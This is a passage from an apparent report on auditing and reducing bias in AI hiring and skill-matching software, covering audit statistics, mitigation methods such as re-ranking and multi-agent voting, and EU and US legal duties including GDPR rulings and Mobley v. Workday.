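An earlier audit shows how much outsiders can learn about a commercial product. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested two products that predict personality from résumés and online profiles. They checked whether each product gave the same person similar scores under similar conditions. The products had to do this whether or not personality predicts job performance, a question the audit didn't try to settle.

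They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Of these, 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they changed one thing at a time where they could and, for each personality trait, calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. They took a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as desirable, following standards from psychology for tests that affect decisions about individuals.

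| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.82–0.92 (PDF and plain text) | 0.98–1.00 (PDF and Word) |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 | As low as 0.09 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| Same résumé about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96–1.00 |

For a few people, Crystal's score for "steadiness" roughly doubled or halved when the file format changed. Humantic AI did much better on format, but its test used different formats from Crystal's, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Some of Humantic AI's other tests compared runs four months apart, so software changes in between could explain part of the difference.

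The researchers also found a privacy problem. When a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI linked the two permanently. When the researchers later submitted a document containing only the email address, the system returned the same personality scores, along with the name, photo and job history from LinkedIn. They used their own accounts for these experiments, but in one participant's case, the system linked the participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone listed as a reference.

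Humantic AI's link between résumés and LinkedIn profiles worked in both directions. A résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" changed the scores of the LinkedIn profile linked to it. Humantic AI's opt-out form also appeared not to work. After the researchers entered people's details in the form, the system kept those people's old scores and produced new ones.

These findings concern personality scores from software that is now about five years old, so they don't describe either company's current products. But the same method would work on a skill extractor. The email link would have been hard to find without submitting documents that no ordinary applicant would send.

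### Comparing selection rates

Once an auditor understands the earlier stages, the last step is to compare outcomes. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which Eightfold also used in its own comparison:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The 0.8 warning level, known as the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb from the 1978 US federal guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law plans to withdraw its part of these guidelines, but the calculation remains useful whatever its legal status.

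New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the minimum calculations, which cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone. The ratio then becomes:

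impact ratio for scores = a group's scoring rate / the highest scoring rate of any group

The two versions can give different results. Suppose two groups have 200 applicants each, and 110 people from the first and 90 from the second score above the median. The scoring rates are 55% and 45%, and their ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. But an employer rarely interviews half of all applicants. If it selects 60 people from the first group and 42 from the second, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and their ratio is 0.70, which fails. An auditor who knows the employer's real cut-off should use it.

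An impact ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that a system is fair either. Choosing applicants at random would give roughly equal selection rates while ignoring their skills. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls the ratio "both limited and misleading" when used alone, and recommends adding counterfactual tests. The ratio is still practical because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants were qualified.

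### Finding where a gap arises

The ratio of 0.70 doesn't show whether the extractor or the matcher caused the gap. To find out, the auditor can replace the extracted profiles with hand-checked ones and run the same matcher with the same cut-off. Here is an invented result for the same 400 applicants:

| Profiles used | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted by the software | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 |
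| Hand-checked | 60 of 200 (30%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.93 |

The gap shrinks from nine percentage points to two, so about seven of the nine points come from extraction. The other two could come from the matcher, real differences in skills, or chance.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio comes from its logarithm, where *x* is the number of people selected from each group and *p* is the selection rate:

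ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √((1 − *p*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)/*x*₂)

For the first row, the square root is √(0.70/60 + 0.79/42), or about 0.175, and the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.99. The data therefore suggest a real difference between the groups but can't show that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. For the second row, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.27.

The overlap between these intervals isn't a good reason to dismiss the effect of extraction, because both rows describe the same people. The auditor should instead count the people whose results differ between the rows. Suppose hand-checking adds five people and removes five in group A, and adds 20 and removes six in group B. Extraction then lowers group B's rate by seven percentage points more than group A's, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points. This is reasonable evidence that the extractor treats the groups differently.

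An audit of final selections alone would give only the 0.70 ratio. The employer might then replace its matcher and keep the extractor that caused most of the problem. Such an audit can also miss errors that cancel out. If the matcher would select 60 people from group A and 72 from group B using correct profiles, but extraction errors reduce group B's total to 60, the final ratio is 1.00.

The main obstacle is time. At 15 minutes per résumé, one person would need 100 hours to check 400 profiles, so an auditor might do this only for a few typical jobs.

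### When many tests give false alarms

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated much of this process in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models wrote 100 base résumés for five jobs, then added cues about sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. An embedding model ranked the candidates, and the researchers calculated nine measures for one neutral and nine altered versions. They included unqualified candidates so that the audit could also detect cues that raised a candidate's rank undeservedly.

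Changes in scores and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the researchers' limits for every version. The average change in rank and the quality of the ranking gave borderline results. One borderline result was for the neutral version, which contained no demographic cue, so a warning on such a dashboard isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

Testing ten versions on nine measures takes 90 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor should expect four or five false alarms even from a fair system. Yashwant and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which applies stricter thresholds to limit the share of false alarms among the reported findings. Without a correction, auditors should treat isolated results with caution. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), for example, some chatbots showed clear effects of gender (*p* < 0.001), but the combined effect of race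 and gender in one of them only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048).

### What audits struggle to measure

Many audits lack the demographic data they need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that Local Law 144 audits can't use guesses about an applicant's sex or ethnicity. People who don't state theirs are therefore left out of the calculation, which can hide a problem if employers ask too late. In the example with 60 and 42 people selected, suppose everyone selected answers but only a quarter of those rejected do. The selection rates then appear to be 63% and 52%, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82. Asking everyone when they apply avoids most of this distortion.

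The New York calculations don't cover age or disability, although age had one of the more consistent effects in experiments on ranking. Data on employees may also become scarcer, because in July the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers give it the demographic make-up of their workforce. Those reports don't cover applicants, but they offer a rough check on whom employers hire.

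Small groups produce unreliable ratios. If an employer selects 30% of its largest group, and five people from a small group have exactly the same chance, there is a 53% probability that one or none of them will be selected, which would put the ratio below 0.8 by luck. With 200 people in the group, the probability of a false alarm falls to about 3%. The New York rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. That is sensible for 250 applicants, but among 10,000 it could exclude a group of nearly 200 people, which is enough for a useful estimate. Pooling several years of data would help small groups, provided the software hasn't changed much.

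Synthetic résumés avoid the privacy problem but may be tidier than real ones. When a language model writes both the original and the altered résumé, it may also change how qualified the person seems. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, because a model may give higher scores to résumés written in its own style.

The advantage of synthetic data is that the auditor can build in a known bias and see whether the test finds it. Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, designed a generator for this purpose, based partly on interviews with HR staff at three Italian companies. One setting controls how strongly a candidate's gender affects their working hours. An audit method that misses a strong bias in such data is unlikely to find a subtle one in real applications.

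The auditor's independence matters too. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, sets out criteria for New York audits in which the audited company analyses its own tool and the auditor evaluates that analysis. This resembles financial auditing and gives the auditor access to real data, but the company can influence which data and cut-offs the analysis uses. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient.

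Rhea and colleagues, by contrast, worked independently. They spent about $3,000 on subscriptions, and when Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, they declined, giving up possible access to the model and its data. They also couldn't rule out that the company had changed its software after discovering the audit.

Finally, an audit of applicants leaves out people who never applied. Fabris and colleagues note that biased decisions early in hiring distort the samples used in later stages. For example, suppose two groups each contain 1,000 suitable people. A recommender shows the job to everyone in the first group and half of the second, and 20% of those who see it apply. The employer then selects 30% of the applicants from each group, which is 60 people from the first and 30 from the second. The impact ratio is 1.00 among applicants but 0.50 among suitable people.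 An auditor could detect this difference only with the recommender's records of who saw the job.

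## Design measures that reduce unfair outcomes, and what they cost

Once an audit finds a gap between groups, developers can change the text that enters the system, the model that processes it, or the ranking that comes out. All three can help, but a measure that narrows one gap often lowers accuracy or widens another.

### Removing proxies from the text

Developers can delete names, pronouns and titles, and replace gendered words such as "fireman" with neutral ones. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested how well this hides a candidate's sex. They used FairCVdb, a dataset of 24,000 synthetic profiles with short biographies. For each of nine embedding models, they trained a classifier to guess the candidate's sex from the biography. The classifiers were right at least 97% of the time with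 the original biographies and about 75% to 80% of the time with the cleaned ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the cleaned biographies still contained many proxies for sex.

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, describe a way to find those proxies. They train a scoring model, then estimate how much each word contributed to its scores. They delete words that affect the scores but seem unrelated to the job or closely related to gender, retrain the model and repeat. They report that their methods kept the model from reproducing the bias in its training data.

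Removing proxies can also remove evidence of skills. The word "midwife" suggests a candidate's sex, but it also shows that they can deliver babies. Peña and colleagues could check their results against the unbiased scores in FairCVdb, whereas a real employer has only its own past decisions for comparison.

Developers can also have a language model rewrite job advertisements to be fairer. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) reports that advertisements rewritten this way matched candidates about as well as the originals.

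### Changing the model or its training data

Another approach is to train the model to ignore sex. In adversarial training, a network turns each profile into an embedding. One part of the model uses the embedding to predict a hiring score, while another tries to guess the candidate's sex from it. The network learns to help the first part and hinder the second. In effect, it minimises:

score error − λ × error in guessing sex

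A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the candidate's sex. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that increasing λ improved fairness mainly with the original biographies. It worked best alongside text cleaning rather than in place of it.

When choosing between versions of the model, the researchers accepted up to 30% more prediction error with the original biographies and 10% more with the cleaned ones. Some of that extra error is desirable, because they measured it against deliberately biased scores. An employer with only biased historical scores couldn't tell how much of the extra error was a real loss of accuracy.

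Changing the training data can make outcomes fairer with a smaller loss of accuracy. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) found in tests on general recommenders that converting the data to percentiles spread attention more fairly between items with little loss of accuracy. The paper does not show that the same holds for jobs.

An employer that uses another company's language model can often change only the prompt. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) asked three small models to suggest jobs for 300 users of a job site, based on the jobs each user had shown interest in. They compared the suggestions when the prompt used "this user" with those when it used "her", "him" or "them", or a description such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

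In the best case, telling Llama 3.1 8B to reflect on possible biases made its treatment of the age groups 74% more even. But the same instruction increased the gap between pronouns from 0.077 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 means every pronoun changed the suggestions equally. For Gemma 2 9B, each of the three fairness instructions roughly tripled that gap. Telling Llama to act as an "unbiased" recommender also made its job suggestions less accurate.

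*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to ignore race and gender partly reduced bias, but moved their answers further from those they gave when they didn't have this information. Removing the information, where possible, is therefore better than asking a model to ignore it.

Developers also need to know which group a model favours before they correct it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details about the employer led four models to favour women. A correction designed to help women would have made that bias worse. Changing the models internally reduced the bias to a low level.

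### Re-ranking the results

Re-ranking changes the order of the list without changing the scores. One method, which LinkedIn researchers proposed for candidate search, starts with a target share for each group. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the method guarantees that the number of people from a group in the first *k* places is that group's target share times *k*, rounded down or up.

The program fills one place at a time. It normally picks the highest scorer from the groups still below their targets, but if a group is about to fall below its minimum, it picks that group's highest scorer.

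Suppose an employer has five interview places and wants 40% of them to go to women. Four men score 90, 88, 86 and 85, and two women score 84 and 80. By score alone, the employer would interview all four men and one woman. Re-ranking to meet the target produces the order 90, 88, 84, 86, 80, which includes both women. The average score falls only from 86.6 to 85.6, but the man who scored 85 loses his interview to a woman who scored 80.

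A candidate's position in the list also matters, because recruiters pay most attention to the top. Yashwant and colleagues describe another algorithm, FA*IR, which applies a statistical guarantee to a protected group's share at every point down the ranking.

Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*, tested FA*IR on job suggestions for 10,000 users in a dataset from the German recruitment site XING. They compared it with their own method, TSF-Fair, which combines two predictions:

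score = α × candidate's interest in the job + (1 − α) × recruiter's interest in the candidate

For each person, the program tries values of α from 0 to 1 and keeps the one that does best on a chosen fairness measure. The groups in this comparison were German and foreign jobs:

| Method | Gap in exposure between German and foreign jobs | Mismatch with users' past choices of country | Accuracy (NDCG) | Match between profile and job |
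|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | 1.00 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| FA*IR | 0.34 | 9.68 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| TSF-Fair, set to reduce the exposure gap | 0.75 | 3.62 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| TSF-Fair, set to respect past choices | 1.00 | 1.69 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Lower is better in the first two columns of figures, and higher is better in the last two. FA*IR reduced the exposure gap by about two-thirds, but its suggestions matched users' past choices of country much less closely. TSF-Fair found jobs that better matched people's industry, field and seniority, but predicted their clicks less accurately.

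The test has two important limits. The dataset had few records of recruiters' behaviour, so Rus and colleagues mostly inferred recruiters' interest from candidates' clicks. They also tested fairness between types of jobs, not between men and women.

### What candidates, recruiters and companies want

These trade-offs partly reflect conflicts between people. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with the Danish job portal Jobindex: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine jobseekers and representatives of five companies.

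Several jobseekers wanted useful feedback after a rejection. Recruiters had limited time, and one admitted losing concentration around the 20th CV. Sales managers wanted small companies to reach candidates as good as those large companies reach. Staff also said some companies had asked them to avoid recent graduates, people near retirement or women with young children, so a recommender that simply gave companies what they wanted would discriminate.

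Most people defined fairness as giving equally qualified individuals the same chance, but many compared groups when asked how to check a list of 20 candidates. For example, if five of the 25 qualified people in the database are women, about one in five of those contacted should be a woman. Researchers call this conditional demographic parity. The result depends on who counts as qualified, which may reflect past discrimination.

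Only one person fully supported equal quotas. Another thought they might be necessary in some fields, and two warned that strict quotas could exclude qualified people. The study included few jobseekers and companies, all connected with one portal, so it can identify conflicts but not show how common each view is.

### The two-stage framework

Forster and colleagues propose a framework that keeps such conflicts visible. It also checks people's profiles before ranking anything.

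In stage 1, which covers the profile, the system extracts a person's skills and then compiles a "bias inventory" of missing fields, uncertain skills, and the results of distributional and counterfactual tests.

*Hard constraints* are problems that stop a profile until someone corrects it. Examples are an empty required field, an unresolved contradiction, and a profile that clearly misrepresents someone in a way related to a protected characteristic. The system marks each profile as approved, needing correction, or blocked pending review.

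*Soft constraints* are problems that the system logs and passes on without blocking the profile. For instance, an audit might show that the extractor credits women with "cleaning" more often than men who describe similar work.

A hard constraint works only if a check detects the problem. The shop worker's profile lacks "train employees" but has no empty fields or contradictions, so the system might approve it unless the worker reviews it first.

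**Stage 2: the ranking.** Three agents, which are programs that each represent one party, rank the possible matches:

- The candidate agent uses the person's skills, preferences, location and preferred working arrangements.
- The company agent uses the person's fit with the role.
- The regulator agent uses fairness thresholds based on the soft constraints, and keeps track of how different groups have fared.

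An agent can be an ordinary recommender, a set of fixed rules or a language model. *Fair Agents* (2026), an earlier framework for such systems, stresses the need to turn each party's goals into something a program can measure.

A voting rule then combines the three rankings. If the result crosses a critical fairness threshold, the system tries other weights or voting rules before it shows anyone the ranking. It logs smaller deviations so the regulator agent can detect gradual drift. Forster and colleagues don't discuss the risk that a system trying enough combinations may find one that passes by chance. The operator should therefore check the chosen combination on new data.

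### How the voting rule can change the winner

Suppose the shop worker is a woman, and the regulator agent's goal is to show women more jobs in male-dominated occupations. The agents rank three jobs:

| Place | Candidate agent | Company agent | Regulator agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Shop supervisor | Shop supervisor | Warehouse team leader |
| 2nd | Warehouse team leader | Call-centre team leader | Call-centre team leader |
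| 3rd | Call-centre team leader | Warehouse team leader | Shop supervisor |

A Borda count gives each job two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. With equal weights, shop supervisor wins with 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. Warehouse team leader gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and call-centre team leader gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

Now suppose the operator gives the candidate and company agents a weight of 3 each and the regulator agent a weight of 5. Warehouse team leader wins with 3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 5 × 2 = 13 points, ahead of shop supervisor with 12 and call-centre team leader with 8.

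The Copeland rule compares the jobs in pairs and counts how many comparisons each one wins. With the same weights of 3, 3 and 5, shop supervisor beats each of the other jobs by 6 to 5, so it wins again. The regulator agent can't change the winner here until its weight is at least as large as the other two combined. Once its weight is larger, its ranking alone determines the result.

Aird and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, observed the same all-or-nothing behaviour when they combined a recommender with a single fairness agent. They tested several voting rules on recommendations of films and small loans. For films, they used fairness agents to give more exposure to films in languages other than English and films with women writers or directors. A score of 1 meant a group had reached its target share.

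Without re-ranking, the average fairness score was 0.31. In one set of tests, a Borda count raised it to 0.71, and adding up the agents' scores directly raised it to 0.80. Both methods reduced accuracy by about 4%. But fairness scores differed between groups, and the score for films by women stayed at about 0.36 under both methods. Results could differ for jobs, especially because a vacancy can be filled, whereas a film can be recommended to any number of people.

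### Measuring fairness over time

A single ranking may look acceptable even if the same group loses a little every day. Aird and colleagues therefore use fairness regret, which adds up an agent's shortfalls over time:

regret = Σ (1 − *m*ₜ)

Here *m*ₜ is the agent's fairness score at time *t*, from 0 (completely unfair) to 1 (its goal is fully met). Scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 give a regret of 0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8. Four scores of 0.8 give the same total, so an operator should also look at how regret builds up over time. Later good results stop regret from growing but don't reduce it, which makes sense if the people who missed out earlier aren't compensated.

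Forster and colleagues define regret slightly differently, as the gap between the ranking that would fully meet an agent's fairness goal and the ranking the system produces.

They suggest organising these checks with the AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. An assessment starts with a description of the system's purpose, users, inputs, outputs and boundaries. Assessors then consider how much protection people need in areas such as fairness, control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. For each area, they set goals and criteria, and record the measures taken and the evidence that those measures work.

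For stage 1, the evidence could include hand-checked résumés and tests of whether corrections take effect. For stage 2, it could include the voting rule, the weights and how the system breaks ties. The catalogue can reveal missing evidence, but it requires a lot of documentation and can't by itself show that a system complies with the EU AI Act.

The framework is conceptual, and nobody has evaluated it as a complete system. Forster and colleagues leave the fairness definitions, thresholds, weights and voting rule open. Testing can show how giving the regulator agent a weight of 5 changes the rankings, but whether it should have that much influence is a value judgement. Strict hard constraints could leave people without any suggestions, while weak ones would let faulty profiles through.

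### Does re-ranking steer people or treat them as group members?

The shop worker may prefer to stay in a shop. If the system ranks warehouse jobs first because she is a woman, it puts a social goal ahead of her own. Forster and colleagues reply that the regulator agent should reorder only jobs that are relevant, attainable and compatible with her preferences. This protects her from unsuitable suggestions, but the relevance ratings may come from the same biased model.

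Another safeguard, from Aird and colleagues, is a system that can give a fairness agent more influence when a user's history suggests an interest in what that agent promotes. In a simulation, ignoring this interest reduced regret more but moved the results further from users' original rankings. The safeguard has a weakness in job matching, where someone's history may be narrow because earlier systems never showed them anything else.

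A ranking without a fairness rule also influences which jobs people apply for. *Designing labor market recommender systems* compared two ways of ranking vacancies for jobseekers. To have a 50% chance of being hired, the typical jobseeker would need an estimated 54 applications if vacancies were ranked by their stated preferences and 12 if ranked by the predicted chance of a match, though the second ranking's jobs would fit their preferences less well. Letting jobseekers choose the ranking would respect their wishes better than choosing for them.

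The objection about groups is harder to answer for applicant ranking, where helping one applicant can hurt another who, like the man who scored 85, did nothing wrong. If the software systematically underrates women's skills, moving women up may bring the ranking closer to their real abilities. But the adjustment is crude, because it also helps women whose résumés the software read correctly and does nothing for men whose résumés it misread. Correcting the extraction errors first would help the people who were misjudged and leave a smaller gap for re-ranking to close.

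## Legal duties and court cases

Lawmakers mostly regulate hiring decisions, and few had skill extraction in mind. A law can therefore cover the low score that ends the shop worker's application but not the missing skill, "train employees", that lowered the score. Many laws also protect only job applicants, so they don't cover people who get poor career advice.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In employment, these include systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Software that ranks applicants by match score is clearly high-risk. The category also includes systems for promotion decisions, so it can cover internal staffing tools.

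The extractor's position is less clear. The Act exempts a system in a high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and the Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. A supplier could argue that skill extraction is such a task.

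However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Copying "ran the stockroom" into a database field probably isn't profiling. Inferring "use stock-control software" from a job title is closer to profiling, and scoring someone's fit for a job almost certainly qualifies.

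A separate extractor that records only stated skills therefore has the strongest case for the exemption. But its provider would still have to explain why the output doesn't materially influence decisions, when one missed phrase lowered the shop worker's score by 30 points out of 100. If the extractor and the ranking model form one product, the whole product is probably high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

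Career guidance gets less attention. A website that shows people selected vacancies may count as targeting job advertisements, but one that suggests occupations or courses probably doesn't. Other high-risk categories cover admission to education and eligibility for essential public services, so they might apply to an employment service that used a model to decide who could join a training programme. They probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that only makes suggestions, but since August 2026 its provider has had to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

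The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, usually the software company, and the "deployer", here the employer:

| Subject | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and bias | Manages risks, examines training data for bias and tests accuracy | Monitors the system, reports serious problems and supplies relevant input data |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand and override it | Assigns competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
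| Records | Writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Information | Gives the employer instructions, including accuracy figures | Tells applicants, affected workers and workers' representatives |
| Before use | Checks that the system complies and registers it | Assesses data protection risks where required |

The duty to provide instructions could matter most for skill extraction because the instructions must, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups. This could give employers recall figures by group, which researchers have rarely measured. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum recall or maximum gap between groups.

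Applicants also gain a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these high-risk duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also exempts most systems already on the market at the start date unless their design later changes significantly, so older extractors could stay outside the rules for years.

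### Data protection rights in Europe

Until then, applicants in the EU rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers every stage of the process, in both hiring and career guidance, because extracted skills, inferred skills and match scores are all information about a person.

The EU's Court of Justice interprets "personal data" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. By the same logic, the shop worker can ask for the whole skill profile, including skills the software inferred.

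The shop worker also has the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, which covers the invented stock-control skill and the missing "train employees". The organisation must normally pass corrections on to anyone who received the data. But the court noted in *Nowak* that candidates can't use this right to correct their wrong exam answers. Similarly, the worker could challenge a score based on a false profile, but probably couldn't demand a higher score just because they disagreed with it. Organisations usually have a month to respond, which may be too late.

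The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, it is allowed only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. If the ground is consent or a contract, the person can ask for human review, give their view and contest the result. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. A suggested course or occupation would rarely have a significant enough effect for the restriction to apply.

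In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a woman a loan. The ruling limits an argument companies have often made, that a person makes the final decision. It could apply to a software company whose match scores largely determine whom employers interview.

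Courts would still have to look at how recruiters use the scores. The *SCHUFA* ruling would probably apply more readily to recruiters who largely follow the software's advice, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, than to recruiters who often overrule it.

The leading ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), about a woman who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what to disclose.

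Skills that hint at someone's religion or health may also trigger the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the court applied those rules to the name of a person's partner because it indirectly revealed that person's sexual orientation.

Access to information can also help with discrimination claims. In *Meister* (2012), an employer twice rejected a woman without an interview, although she met the job's requirements, and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. The court ruled that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could take the employer's refusal to provide it into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

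### Disparate impact and the US federal retreat

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. Unequal recall, where a system misses more of one group's skills than another's, would usually be treated as disparate impact because it is rarely intentional.

To make a disparate impact claim, applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice they are challenging and show that it caused the disparity. They don't need to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The law can therefore apply to a skill extractor or match score because of its effect on hiring, but proving causation can require evidence of how the software works internally.

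On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order didn't repeal civil rights laws, so applicants can still sue, but they now have less federal help with finding evidence and paying for experts.

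### State and city laws

States and cities have filled part of the gap, though their laws differ in what they cover and when they apply. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, described most of the following state rules in September 2026:

| Place | What triggers the rules | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | A score, ranking or skill label that strongly influences screening | Yearly bias audit and notice | July 2023 |
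| California, employment rules | A system that makes or helps make an employment decision | No discrimination, even through a supplier's tool | October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Technology that replaces human decision-making | More disclosure, and an opt-out or a documented exception | January 2027 |
| Illinois | AI used in decisions on hiring, training, discipline or dismissal | Notice and no discrimination | January 2026 |
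| Texas | AI used with intent to discriminate | No intentional discrimination | January 2026 |
| Colorado | Automated technology used in "consequential decisions" | Notice and disclosure | January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Technology that uses personal data in employment decisions | Notice with the product's name and the data it uses | October 2027 |

California's employment rules cover the widest range of software, because they apply even to tools that only help with a decision. Employers remain responsible for tools they buy, and the supplier may count as their agent, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026). Agencies investigating a complaint can consider whether anyone tested the tool for bias. The state's privacy rules may not apply to an employer whose recruiters review every score, even if the recruiters rarely change the outcome.

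Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI, but the details of this notice remain unsettled. In May 2026 the state proposed requiring employers to name the product and its developer, describe its purpose and list the personal data it collects. It withdrew the proposal in June without publishing a replacement.

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone much further, requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and to assess the risks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A judge froze enforcement on April 27, and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the requirements for risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. The lawsuit was still on hold in September, and xAI can challenge the new law after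 Colorado issues its final rules.

Connecticut also bars employers from using their reliance on AI as a defence against discrimination claims, though courts can still consider an employer's efforts to test for bias. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the rule's start date as October 1, 2026.

### Compliance in New York City

New York City's rules come closest to naming skill extraction. Local Law 144 covers a "simplified output", and the rules give assigning a skill to a candidate as an example. Converting a résumé from a PDF doesn't count as one. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the extracted skills with the résumé.

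The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It also protects only people who have applied for a specific job or promotion, so it largely doesn't cover candidate search and career guidance.

Few employers publish the required information. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some didn't use such tools and others could decide that their tools didn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

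The New York State Comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising if applicants don't know that software scored them. Companies can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if someone detects the violation.

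### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case concerns software that matches people by skills. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time.

According to the ruling by Lin (2024) in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the plaintiff applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another job allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, so it contains proxies for his race, sex and age.

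The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, one of the tools at issue. The software extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also report that a score is pending or cannot be given. Employers can turn the feature on or off.

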